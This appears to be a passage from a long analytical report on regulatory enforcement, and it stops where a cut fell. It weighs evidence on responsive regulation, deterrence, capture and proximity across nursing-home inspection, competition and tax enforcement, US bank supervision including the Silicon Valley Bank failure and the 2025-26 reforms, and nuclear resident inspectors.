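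The nursing home researchers also compared whole inspection teams, which partly avoids this problem because a team brings its general outlook to every home it visits. Homes improved after visits from teams that believed in showing clear disapproval while still treating staff as decent people, which Braithwaite calls reintegrative shaming. Homes got worse after visits from teams that treated offenders as bad people, and those visited by tolerant, understanding teams fell in between. This kind of disapproval worked only where the home and the team had some tie to each other, and made no difference elsewhere. That is encouraging for on-site inspection, because daily contact creates such ties, but it may also make inspectors reluctant to disapprove.

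Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) surveyed inspectors for *In and Out of the Revolving Door* and found that sympathy for firms' problems and a lack of toughness were separate traits. This supports the view that trusting firms is different from being soft on them.

The interviews also allowed a test of ordinary deterrence theory. In the simplest version, the expected cost of breaking a rule is

chance of detection × chance that detection leads to a sanction × size of the sanction

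If managers calculate this way, the likelihood of detection, the likelihood of sanctions and the severity of sanctions should each predict how well they comply. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) found partial support for detection only. Directors who thought detection likely tended to comply better, both in their own accounts and in the official records, but neither the likelihood nor the severity of sanctions predicted compliance. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) used repeated observations of the same homes and again found partial support for detection.

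This result is odd under the previous section's model of the firm, where detection matters only because punishment follows it. The nursing home directors seem to have minded being caught even when they did not expect a penalty, perhaps because they disliked the embarrassment, the argument with the inspector, or the thought of having let residents down. But the government had only a narrow range of sanctions for nursing homes, so the study cannot show how directors would have responded to a severe one.

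### A regulator with a reputation for toughness

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) was a very different agency. Allan Fels, who chaired it from 1995 to 2003, publicised its enforcement actions aggressively. He thought publicity would frighten firms into obeying the law and protect the agency from private lobbying. Some business lawyers complained that the ACCC used "a sledgehammer to crack a nut", and predicted that firms would stop cooperating if they felt badly treated.

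Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, tested both views with a questionnaire, which they sent to 2,321 of the largest Australian businesses shortly after Fels retired. They got 999 replies, a response rate of 43 percent. Firms rated the ACCC on five scales:

- how likely and how severe its enforcement was
- how well it chose its priorities
- how justly it treated firms
- how far it would go to help a firm comply
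- how willing it was to revise a bad opinion of a firm

Parker and Nielsen then grouped firms with similar combinations of answers. The table compares what managers in each group said they did to make sure the firm obeyed the law, and their attitudes towards obeying it.

| How the firm saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Compliance effort | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening: likely to punish, not very fair or flexible | 46% | Baseline | Baseline |
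| Unthreatening: fair and accommodating, less likely to punish | 35% | Lower | No better |
| Professional: likely to punish, and also fair | 19% | Same as baseline | Better |

After Parker and Nielsen adjusted for each firm's size, resources, management and past dealings with the ACCC, firms that found the regulator unthreatening still made less effort than firms that found it threatening. The gap was roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not large. It was more than half a standard deviation before the adjustments, so those factors accounted for much of the raw difference.

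They also ran the five scales separately. A firm one standard deviation higher on the enforcement scale scored about 0.23 standard deviations higher on compliance effort. The figure for the firm's own resources was 0.34, so resources mattered more than the firm's opinion of the regulator. The regulator's willingness to help had a small positive coefficient (0.08), and its willingness to revise an opinion had a small negative one (−0.07). Willingness to revise an opinion also went with a weaker sense of duty to obey the law, perhaps because managers conclude that they can persuade such a regulator to change its mind. If so, inspectors should give advice freely but be slow to change a verdict, though coefficients this small are only weak evidence for that.

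Firms that thought the ACCC unjust were more inclined to resist it, which gives Fels's critics some support. But firms that expected tough enforcement felt slightly more obliged to obey, whereas the critics had predicted that fear would weaken firms' sense of duty. Parker and Nielsen also point out that large firms have a reason to exaggerate complaints about fairness, because such complaints can weaken a regulator that is doing its job.

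Like other surveys taken at one point in time, the study cannot rule out that some firms call the regulator unfair because they already dislike competition law. It also measures compliance effort rather than compliance itself, and a company can train its staff and appoint a compliance manager while continuing to fix prices.

Fear of enforcement predicted effort to comply among large Australian companies, while fear of sanctions predicted nothing in Australian nursing homes. These findings may be consistent, because Parker and Nielsen's enforcement scale for the companies combines the chance of being investigated with the size of the penalty, whereas the nursing home studies measured the two separately. The chance of detection could explain most of any deterrent effect in both settings.

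### Firms seldom meet the pyramid

The surveys described so far measured opinions of a regulator. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tried to measure how regulators and firms interact, by asking firms how each side had reacted to the other during an investigation. They looked for two versions of the theory, one that was tit for tat and one that drew on restorative justice, in which an offender takes part in a dialogue about how to put things right.

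They found little sign that regulators were using tit for tat. Where they did use it, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed firms' behaviour, but it did not change their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour. A regulator who wants to improve both might need to combine the two approaches, which is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite advise. But their theory is about using the approaches in sequence, which is difficult to test if regulators rarely do so.

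Firms may also misread a regulator that does follow responsive regulation. Van der Heijden (2020), in *Responsive regulation in practice*, reviewed the academic research for a network of New Zealand regulators and found several examples. At the Dutch food safety authority, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found that firms thought inspectors harsher than the inspectors meant to be. Harsh treatment was likely to make already sceptical firms more sceptical. Other researchers found that people who knew little about the rules tended to experience a step up the enforcement pyramid as bullying. Van der Heijden advises regulators to explain the approach to firms at the beginning.

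### Getting tougher, and starting tough

Mining in New South Wales shows how an abrupt change in enforcement style can go wrong. The state's inspectors traditionally relied on advice and persuasion, until political pressure after a mining disaster pushed them into a much tougher approach. Gunningham and Sinclair, who did fieldwork in the industry, concluded that the old approach could lead to capture and that the new one could be just as counterproductive. Inspectors and mine operators deal with each other constantly, so they depend on trust. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from one industry, but it is closer to an embedded regulator's situation than most of the surveys are. The danger is realistic because a lenient inspector is most likely to become strict just after an accident, when the public is angry and the firm has most to hide.

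Studies elsewhere also favour a middle course. Peter May and Søren Winter, who studied the regulation of Danish farms, warned in 1999 that a more formal stance can "backfire once a certain threshold of formalism has been reached". Parker and Nielsen discuss earlier work, including the Danish research and a study of erosion control by Raymond Burby and Robert Paterson, and say that most of it found a mix of cooperation and deterrence effective.

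That leaves open whether coercion or cooperation should come first. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, local officials began by enforcing a new energy efficiency rule formally and coercively. Firms learned from this that officials were serious about the rule and what they had to do to comply. Officials relaxed once they knew the firms and had seen their compliance plans, and the energy savings were substantial. Jungmin Zhu and Marian Chertow, who studied the case, call this sequence an inverse enforcement pyramid.

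Other research in van der Heijden's review supports penalizing firms early in some settings. An early fine can prove that the regulator has power and will use it. Where the rule of law is weak, a regulator that starts out friendly may seem easy to manipulate. A new oversight body has a similar problem even in a country with strong courts, because no firm has yet seen it punish anyone.

### What tax offices have learned

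Van der Heijden thinks the evidence for responsive regulation is strongest in taxation. He counts Florida's revenue department, which collected more tax, among the substantial successes. He adds that governments can get large results from modest efforts in taxation, so the same approach may do less elsewhere.

The Australian Taxation Office was an early adopter of responsive regulation. In the late 1990s, many Australians thought it acceptable not to pay tax on cash income and doubted that the office could catch them. The office built a "Compliance Model" that matched its responses to taxpayers' attitudes, with education for those willing to comply and prosecution for the few who had stopped caring about the rules. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes the difficulties of putting it into practice. Officials used to following procedures now had to consider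 effort and contrition as well as the size of the offence.

One of her examples shows a problem with friendly visits. The office sent staff to make walk-in visits to small businesses, including used-car dealers, to check business registrations and establish a good working relationship. The dealers didn't believe this was the purpose, because the government already had their registration details. The staff were unsure whether they should also look for signs of evasion. The office sometimes acted on suspicions that arose during a visit, so the dealers' doubts were justified. Vivienne Waller, who studied the visits, questioned what good could come of a process whose real purpose differed from its stated one. Regulators who work inside firms face this problem every day, and the firm's staff need to know from the start whether a conversation over lunch can end up in a report.

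In *'Trust me, I'm the taxman'*, Murphy surveyed 2,301 Australians whom the tax office had accused of avoidance. She argues that threats can produce the opposite of the behaviour the authorities want, and that trust in the authorities' motives matters just as much for compliance. However, some of these people may have lost their trust because of the accusation, so her results may not describe taxpayers in general.

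They are also weak evidence about large companies, which have tax lawyers and deal with the authorities every year. The programmes closest to embedded regulation, Dutch horizontal monitoring and the American Compliance Assurance Process, give tax authorities real-time access to large firms. A car dealer's reaction to an unexpected visit is a poor guide to how a multinational behaves when it has agreed to such access.

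### When firms promise to police themselves

Under the Audit Policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had since 1995, a firm that finds, reports and corrects its own violation and prevents it from happening again may get a much smaller civil penalty and avoid criminal prosecution. In return, the agency saves on inspections. The EPA created the policy after several firms received severe penalties for violations they had reported themselves, which gave other firms a reason not to report theirs.

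The danger in any such bargain is symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the procedures a rule requires without changing the conduct it targets. Bridget Hutter, who studied railway health and safety in Britain, described how companies can have the systems the law requires but not use them, or employ staff who do not understand what the systems are for.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when self-regulation works. Van der Heijden concludes from their research that monitoring, rather than severe penalties, keeps self-regulating firms alert. He also cites them for the view that firms need to know the regulator will carry out its threats, so he still thinks penalties are necessary. The emphasis on monitoring fits the nursing home results, where directors complied more when they expected to be caught.

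This suggests a division of labour in which the firm does its own checking, which it can do far more often than an on-site overseer, and the overseer uses the time saved to find out whether anyone acts on the results.

### Adding up the studies

Van der Heijden began with 1,012 journal articles and kept the 65 that assessed how responsive regulation performs. Thirty of them reported direct observations, and the other 35 offered indirect or counterfactual evidence. Some of the 30 covered the same case, so together they provided 24 separate examples. Most involved tit for tat, and only two involved tripartism.

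Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight of the 24 cases and worse in six. The other ten either showed no difference or had results that depended on how officials applied it, how firms experienced it and what other reforms were under way.

Eight successes in 14 cases is very weak evidence, because a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in 14 tosses about 40 percent of the time. The count also treats large and slight successes as equal, and in half of the successful cases nobody had quantified the improvement. Many of the studies looked at only the first few years after a reform, and it is not always clear whether the regulators meant to follow the theory or researchers decided afterwards that they had. In Jiangsu, one of the successes, officials moved down the enforcement pyramid rather than up. That case supports adjusting to how firms behave, but it is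 evidence against always starting with persuasion.

The review is more useful on how the approach fails. Without training, inspectors with more discretion treat similar firms differently and sometimes favour friends. There is some evidence that enforcement became less arbitrary when inspectors reviewed each other's decisions. Agencies may also pursue easy cases because hard ones are more likely to embarrass them. Third parties report what they can see, so an agency that relies on them can spend its time on conspicuous, minor violations and miss hidden, dangerous ones. Ayres and Braithwaite use the favourable example of cold dinners in a nursing home, which residents notice at once. Residents would be much less likely to notice a dosing error.

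### Why gentle inspectors look better than they are

Regulators tend to be gentler with firms that already comply. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen found that inspectors respond to a firm's past record and apparent willingness to improve, as well as to the violations they find. Inspectors are supposed to do this under responsive regulation, but it means a simple comparison will show better compliance among gently treated firms than strictly treated ones, even if gentle treatment has no effect.

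Suppose that 60 of 100 nursing homes are well run and meet 90 percent of the standards, while the other 40 are badly run and meet 50 percent. The inspectors' manner doesn't affect compliance at either kind of home. The inspectors can usually tell the two kinds apart, so they trust 80 percent of the well-run homes and 20 percent of the badly run ones.

| | Well run | Badly run | Average compliance |
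|---|---|---|---|
| Homes the inspectors trust | 48 | 8 | 84% |
| Homes they distrust | 12 | 32 | 61% |

A researcher would find compliance 23 percentage points higher in trusted homes, even though trust had no effect. The gap would be larger if inspectors were better at judging homes. If they trusted 95 percent of the well-run homes and 5 percent of the badly run ones, it would be about 36 points. An embedded inspector probably judges a firm better than a visitor does, so a simple comparison of trusted firms with others may be even more misleading when inspectors work on site. Researchers can adjust for a firm's earlier record, but inspectors also react to things that are never recorded, such as a new manager who seems to be struggling.

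Another difficulty is that compliance figures often come from the inspectors whose style is in question. Say an inspector records 80 of a plant's 100 violations one year and, on better terms with the manager, records 56 the next. The official figures show a 30 percent improvement. But if the inspector now records only half of the violations, the plant had 112 in the second year, and compliance has worsened. Conversely, a manager who trusts the inspector may point out faults that nobody would otherwise have found, and a safer plant will then have a worse record.

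The warning about soft regulators holds up fairly well against these problems. If regulators are gentler with good firms, firms that see their regulator as gentle should comply better. In Parker and Nielsen's survey, those firms made less effort to comply, so this kind of selection would tend to hide the result rather than create it. The data also came from managers rather than inspectors, so friendly inspectors could not have made their own record look better, though managers' reports have other problems.

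The evidence on detection is also reasonably good. In the nursing homes, directors who expected inspectors to catch violations complied better, both by their own account and by the official one. The link need not be causal, because a conscientious director might both run a good home and believe that inspectors notice everything. But this result bears most directly on whether to put an inspector on site, since someone in the building every day ought to make detection seem more likely. Detection may not stay likely after the inspector has been there for three years.

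The case that trust improves compliance is weaker, because it relies heavily on comparisons that selection could explain, though the comparison of inspection teams is harder to dismiss. The evidence that fair treatment improves attitudes is more consistent. Better attitudes may matter in the long run, but Nielsen and Parker found that attitudes improved without any change in behaviour. Few agencies have used the full pyramid, so how well it works is mostly unknown.

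An agency with a few hundred sites could learn more from an experiment than from another survey. It could assign inspectors to sites at random, then have a second team that has never met the managers reinspect a random sample of the sites.

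## Placing examiners inside banks

Nobody has run that experiment on American bank examiners, but their agencies have closed field offices and reassigned staff, often for reasons unrelated to any particular bank. Economists have used those changes to estimate what examiners learn by being close to a bank and what happens when they leave. There is less evidence about the drawbacks of closeness, and most of it comes from insiders and government auditors.

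### Who works in the bank

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the state-chartered banks that belong to its system, as well as bank holding companies, which are banks' parent companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks it insures. A small bank usually gets one full examination every 12 to 18 months, while a large bank has its own team that examines it all year. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the OCC's teams for large and midsize banks work either in the agency's offices or at the bank.

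In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank, according to GAO's 2019 review of the agency. Each bank's team has an examiner-in-charge and smaller groups that each follow one kind of risk, such as consumer compliance. Specialists who work across several banks advise the teams. Each team carries out a series of examinations during the year, each on one product, function or risk, and talks to the bank's managers between them. Examiners on site can interview managers in person, watch the bank's operations and read its detailed records. The agencies also collect confidential data, unavailable to investors, on individual loans.

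### How a concern becomes an order

Suppose an examiner at a national bank thinks that the bank is underestimating its losses on loans. Under the OCC's procedures, the concern goes through these steps:

1. The lead examiner combines the team's findings in an internal memo.
2. Managers and specialists review the memo and decide which findings the evidence supports.
3. The agency sends the bank a supervisory letter. A significant problem appears in it as a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which explains the problem, its cause and what will happen if the bank ignores it. The MRA also tells the bank what to correct and asks it to commit to a date.
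4. The bank replies within 30 days with a plan. Examiners check its progress every quarter until they are satisfied that the repair will last.
5. If the bank makes too little progress, the agency can take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding that commits the bank to repairs, and then formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine.

The agency also rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and gives it an overall rating on the same scale. The Fed generally takes informal action when the overall rating is 3 and formal action when it is 4 or 5. The OCC will probably take formal action at a 3.

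These steps amount to an enforcement pyramid, and the OCC does sometimes move up it. GAO describes a community bank that received several findings about poor risk assessment. About three months later, the OCC examined the bank's financial technology business, found two violations of law and took informal action. The bank failed to carry out the plan it had agreed to and kept expanding that business, so the OCC took formal action.

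The process can be slow. Of the 6,775 concerns that the OCC raised between January 2018 and May 2023, banks resolved about 72 percent within two years, but 12 percent stayed open for more than four. The OCC publishes its formal enforcement actions but keeps MRAs confidential, so for years the bank and its examiners may be the only people who know about a problem.

### What examiners learn from being close

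A rating adds information only if the examiner knows more than an analyst could work out from the bank's accounts. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (2026), by Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, looks for this extra knowledge in the confidential ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. All four economists work in the Federal Reserve System.

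They first predicted each rating from information available before the examination. The basic model uses the company's previous rating, size, equity, securities, loans and profits, and it explains 72.5 percent of the variation in ratings. They then rounded the prediction to a whole grade and calculated

deviation = actual rating − predicted rating

If the model predicts 2.2 and the examiner gives a 3, the deviation is +1, so the examiner was tougher than the model predicted. Ignoring signs, the average deviation was 0.219, equivalent to about 22 one-grade departures per 100 examinations. Deviations were smaller where the examiner had less opportunity to learn private information.

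| Circumstance | Change in average deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's office at least 50 miles away, compared with under 25 | −0.033 | 15% |
| Examination done off site | −0.027 | 12% |
| Both of these | about −0.07 | about a third |
| Company's shares publicly traded | −0.042 | about 20% |

The distance result held when Beyhaghi and colleagues compared different examiners' ratings of the same bank. The off-site result did not hold, perhaps because few banks switched between on-site and off-site examinations. They also checked whether supervisors had assigned examinations according to private worries about a bank. If so, past or future assignments should have predicted the current deviation, but they did not.

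These results do not rule out capture. A deviation measures how far a rating departs from the model, and an examiner who gives a friendly banker a 2 instead of a 3 departs from it as much as one who has found hidden losses. The economists ignored the direction of deviations in this part of the study because private information can be good or bad, so the distance results do not show whether nearby examiners were tougher or softer. Their best evidence that closeness brings information is that working off site mattered more at private companies, which outsiders know least about, but examiners and owners may also know each other best at private local banks.

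They then looked at what banks did in the following year. A rating one grade tougher than predicted was associated with about 5.9 percent fewer assets, a fall of 2.1 percentage points in loans as a share of assets, and capital ratios 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Banks barely responded to lenient ratings, except that bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3 percent of assets. This rise fits poorly with the view that deviations reflect better information, because if lenient examiners had known something good about a bank that its accounts didn't show, its bad loans should not have risen. Some of the leniency was probably a mistake or a favour, or it encouraged the bank to take more risk.

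Some examiners were also tougher than others wherever they went. An examiner whose ratings of other banks averaged one grade tougher than predicted gave the next bank a rating about a quarter of a grade tougher. Tough examiners did not seem to be assigned banks that had started with worse ratings, so this looks like a difference between the examiners themselves. A bank that has the same examiner for years is judged by that person's standards throughout, which is a reason to have someone else review the ratings.

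Examiners' overall leniency varied over time. Ratings were most lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, by an average of 0.28 of a grade, and toughest in 2014. They were lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The crisis figure may partly reflect delay, since a bank's accounts can deteriorate faster than an agency changes its rating. But a slow downgrade also leaves a weak bank with too good a grade.

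The study is only indirect evidence on whether to station a team inside a giant bank. Half of the observations are of companies with assets below about $583 million, and the largest institutions leave the sample in 2019, when the Fed moved them to a different rating system. "On site" in this data mostly means that examiners came to the bank to do their work, not that they were permanently based there.

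### What happens when examiners leave

Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela (2021) studied banks whose regulator closed the field office that had supervised them, so that examiners had farther to travel. Compared with similar banks, these banks paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money and became riskier. This is better evidence about effects on risk than a comparison of near and distant banks, because the banks did not choose to move away from their examiners. But the agency decided which offices to close, and it could have picked places where it expected little trouble.

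Supervision declined more drastically in 1983, when the office responsible for savings and loan associations in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its staff did not move, and it carried out fewer examinations. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the associations under the office grew quickly and took more risk, and that their later failures cost more. Texas also had an oil and property boom and bust in those years, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of losing examiners.

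European research on inspections reaches a similar conclusion. According to Beyhaghi and colleagues, Paolo Angelini and colleagues, and separately Diana Bonfim and colleagues, found that on-site inspections made banks take less risk and lend less to weak firms.

Together these studies are good evidence for sending examiners to banks and keeping their offices nearby. They don't show that examiners should be based inside banks, because the closures and the 1983 relocation reduced supervision as a whole, and the European inspectors only visited.

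### Deference at the New York Fed

After the financial crisis, William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on confidential interviews with the Fed's staff, who described a habit of deferring to the banks and a fear of contradicting superiors. Managers wanted consensus, which weakened findings as they moved up the hierarchy. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

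Beim's evidence comes from a small number of employees, who spoke just after a disaster that gave them reason to blame the institution. But they were describing their own workplace, and Dudley had commissioned the criticism himself. The report also suggests that capture can happen between an examiner and a manager who has little contact with the bank. An outspoken examiner on site is of little use if her managers remove her findings.

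The New York Fed then hired more specialists for its teams at the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from the recordings.

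In one recording, examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the senior Fed official at Goldman thought was legal but shady. They question Goldman about it, and afterwards one examiner worries that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Examiners do depend on what a bank volunteers, so an advocate of cooperative compliance could defend this reasoning, but the bank loses nothing by telling examiners about its deals if they never act on what they hear.

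The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra for her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The recordings are more useful than either side's account of the firing because listeners can hear how examiners talked, although Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast.

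### What GAO found at the OCC and the FDIC

In 2019, GAO examined whether the OCC would notice regulatory capture. The auditors interviewed 69 OCC employees who worked on large banks and read the files of three examinations. The OCC did not require teams to record the internal discussions, or the conversations with banks, that led to important decisions, and it told them to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager dropped a finding after a call from the bank, a later reviewer might find no record of either.

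When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its media coverage and how often examiners rotated among banks. GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three.

The agency has since improved its records. By the time of GAO's 2024 review, its form for large banks required examiners to explain why a proposed MRA had not reached the final letter. This safeguard against the problem Beim described takes little effort, and any embedded regulator could copy it.

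GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) drew on interviews with 44 examination staff at the FDIC and a review of the files of ten banks. FDIC managers sometimes failed to explain why they had concluded that a bank had fixed a problem. FDIC policy called for a review of an examiner-in-charge's work if the examiner took a job at a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. But the agency had no process for asking departing employees where they were going, so it could not reliably tell when a review was needed.

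This evidence doesn't prove that a bank captured any examiner. The auditors tested safeguards in small samples, and an honest examiner can keep careless records. But the 2020 review lists pressures like those Kwak described, such as a bank making disagreement unpleasant and cooperation rewarding. An examiner could give in to these pressures without breaking any ethics rule, and the more complete records would at least let a colleague see the result.

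### The plan to move examiners out of bank offices

The most direct way to weaken social ties between examiners and bankers is to move the examiners out of the banks. In 2013, a panel of international experts reviewed the OCC's supervision of large banks. The OCC then planned to move many of its resident examiners into its own offices, but paused the plan in 2017.

The argument for moving examiners out of banks is that they would be more independent. Examiners who work together hear their colleagues' opinions every day and can compare one bank with another. But an examiner inside a bank can easily ask for a file or put a quick question to a manager, and may notice things that nobody would put in a report. Keeping examiners there also avoids the cost of new offices.

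The OCC seems to have ended up with some examiners inside banks and others in its own offices. GAO reported in January 2019 that large-bank teams worked in OCC offices or on site with banks, and gave almost the same description in November 2024, seven years after the pause.

The evidence on distance suggests that a nearby office might keep much of the benefit. In Beyhaghi and colleagues' data, the effect of proximity was strongest at short distances and much weaker beyond 50 miles, so an office a few streets away would still be close. Examiners could do their formal examinations at the bank and write up their conclusions elsewhere. They would miss some casual conversations, and no study has measured how much examiners learn from those.

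### Seeing the problem at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which the San Francisco Fed supervised, had put much of its money into long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money if the bank looked weak. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

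Supervisors can fail in such a case by missing the problem or by finding it and not acting. More examiners on site might help them find the problem but would do little to make them act on it. That requires deadlines and a clear decision about who can order the bank to change.

Much of what went wrong here was a failure to act. GAO found that the Fed had identified numerous concerns at the bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action. It began work on an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished when the bank failed eight months later. The Fed also took about ten months to issue an informal action against another large institution after downgrading it in June 2022. In the earlier model, p was low even though examiners had noticed many problems.

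GAO thinks a gap in the rules may have contributed to the delay. The OCC has had enforceable standards for risk management at large banks since 2014. The Fed had only guidance, and it had said in a 2021 rule that it would not take enforcement action against a bank for ignoring guidance. Fed officials replied that they could already act against any unsafe practice, which weakens the legal explanation for the delay and makes the delay harder to excuse.

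In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced preliminary findings from a review by the consultancy Starling Advisory Group. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The phrase "knew or should have known" combines the two failures. If supervisors knew, the Fed needs to change how it makes decisions, but if they only should have known, it needs better examinations.

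Starling blamed a culture in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and confusion over who could make decisions. Neither problem is capture, since examiners who fear being wrong may let a violation pass without sympathizing with the bank. But the bank's depositors are no better off than if the examiners had been captured.

The review also found that looser bank rules adopted in 2018 had not caused the delays, which conflicts with some conclusions of the Fed's own 2023 review. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused it of trying to "rewrite history". She had earlier objected to hiring Starling because of its connections to Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision until October 2021. The Fed has not released the full report. Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary version mainly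 assesses three earlier government reviews. It should therefore change few minds about the 2018 rules. The finding about indecision is easier to accept because it fits the slow enforcement that GAO had already documented.

### New limits on what examiners can demand

The agencies were already changing supervision before Starling reported. The Fed released new principles for its examiners in November 2025, which, as Sweet (2025) reported, won praise from industry groups and criticism from Bowman's predecessor. Bowman described the aim as sharpening the agency's focus on serious financial risks, in the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement. The current version is *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, by Guynn and Williams (2026), two senior officials in the Fed's supervision division. Their main instructions are:

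- Examiners may issue an MRA on safety grounds only if the problem has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or creates "a significant probability of significant harm".
- Enforcement action against an unsafe practice needs an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, or abnormal harm that has already happened.
- If the bank finds a problem itself and promptly begins a reasonable repair, examiners should normally make a nonbinding observation instead of issuing an MRA.
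- Examiners should usually rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm a repair, and should close the matter without waiting to see whether the repair lasts.
- Teams at the largest banks should stop doing reviews that compare several banks at once, unless a senior official decides that a particular review is worth its cost.

A clear threshold could help examiners who hesitate because they are unsure what justifies a finding, and they will have more time for serious risks if they write fewer findings about paperwork. But MRAs are near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, where a warning is easy to issue and the bank still has time to respond. If examiners must first show that significant harm is likely, they may lose the chance to prevent it with an early warning.

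Under the new principles, a loss counts as significant harm if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised when its assets are valued at current prices. Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses eventually exceeded its capital, so examiners in 2022 could probably have met this standard. It is less clear that they could have met it for the earlier concerns about governance and risk management, and acting on those might have led the bank to change course before the losses grew. Starling also found that the bank was not ready to borrow from the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility. Under the principles, examiners should not require banks to place assets there in advance as a condition of borrowing later, though they can still test a bank's readiness in other ways.

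Several of the changes make an on-site team more dependent on the bank. Examiners who accept an internal auditor's conclusion need to know that the auditor is willing to contradict the bank's managers. The teams will also make fewer comparisons with other banks, which help them notice when they have begun to treat one bank's habits as normal. The Fed also encourages banks to tell senior supervisors when examiners break the principles. That protects banks from arbitrary demands, but it may add to the caution that Starling found.

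The OCC and the FDIC adopted similar standards in a final rule on 27 August 2026. The riskier the bank, the less harm is needed for a finding, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). The OCC also published its manual on MRAs for the first time, so outsiders can see the standards its examiners are supposed to apply. Later administrations will find the new standards harder to reverse because they are in regulation, as Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* said of the earlier proposals.

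The agencies are making these changes with fewer people. Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) reported a plan to cut staff in the Fed's supervision division by roughly 30 percent, and Mondaq noted that the agencies had lost experienced examiners to layoffs and retirements. Small banks will also see examiners less often. Since September 2026, banks with up to $6 billion in assets, rather than $3 billion, have been able to qualify for examinations every 18 months instead of every 12, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

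Two other changes deal with slow decisions. Senior Fed officials now receive monthly reports of unresolved concerns, which makes it harder for a manager to delay acting on one. And on 6 October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would organise supervision into five regions, each with one leader responsible for all of it, replacing an arrangement based on its twelve regional banks. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader noted in *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) that examiners would stay in their present locations and keep their current banks. The Fed is therefore changing who decides how to handle an examiner's concern, but examiners will remain as close to their banks as before.

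## Placing inspectors in nuclear plants and aircraft factories

Unlike many bank examiners, resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have permanent posts at the plants they oversee. At Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead authorised the company's own employees to act for the government. Investigators have described serious failures in both industries in detail.

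### A permanent post at one plant

Nuclear inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices. They spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and the rest preparing and writing up, according to *Is It Working*, an early government review of the later move to resident inspectors. In June 1974 a two-year trial began in which two inspectors lived near the four reactor sites they covered. The NRC's commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and the full programme started in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

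The agency now has about 150 resident inspectors. It generally assigns two to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the faults it recorded. They do some inspections at night and on weekends. Employees can bring them safety concerns, and residents are the first officials to assess an accident. Specialists from the regional offices visit to cover subjects such as engineering and radiation protection.

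Most resident inspectors live near the plant. The NRC discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and inspectors must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with someone who works there. The agency also limits how long they stay. In the 1990s the limit was five years, which the NRC (1997) thought had helped keep residents objective. It later became seven, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised it to ten because the posts were hard to fill.

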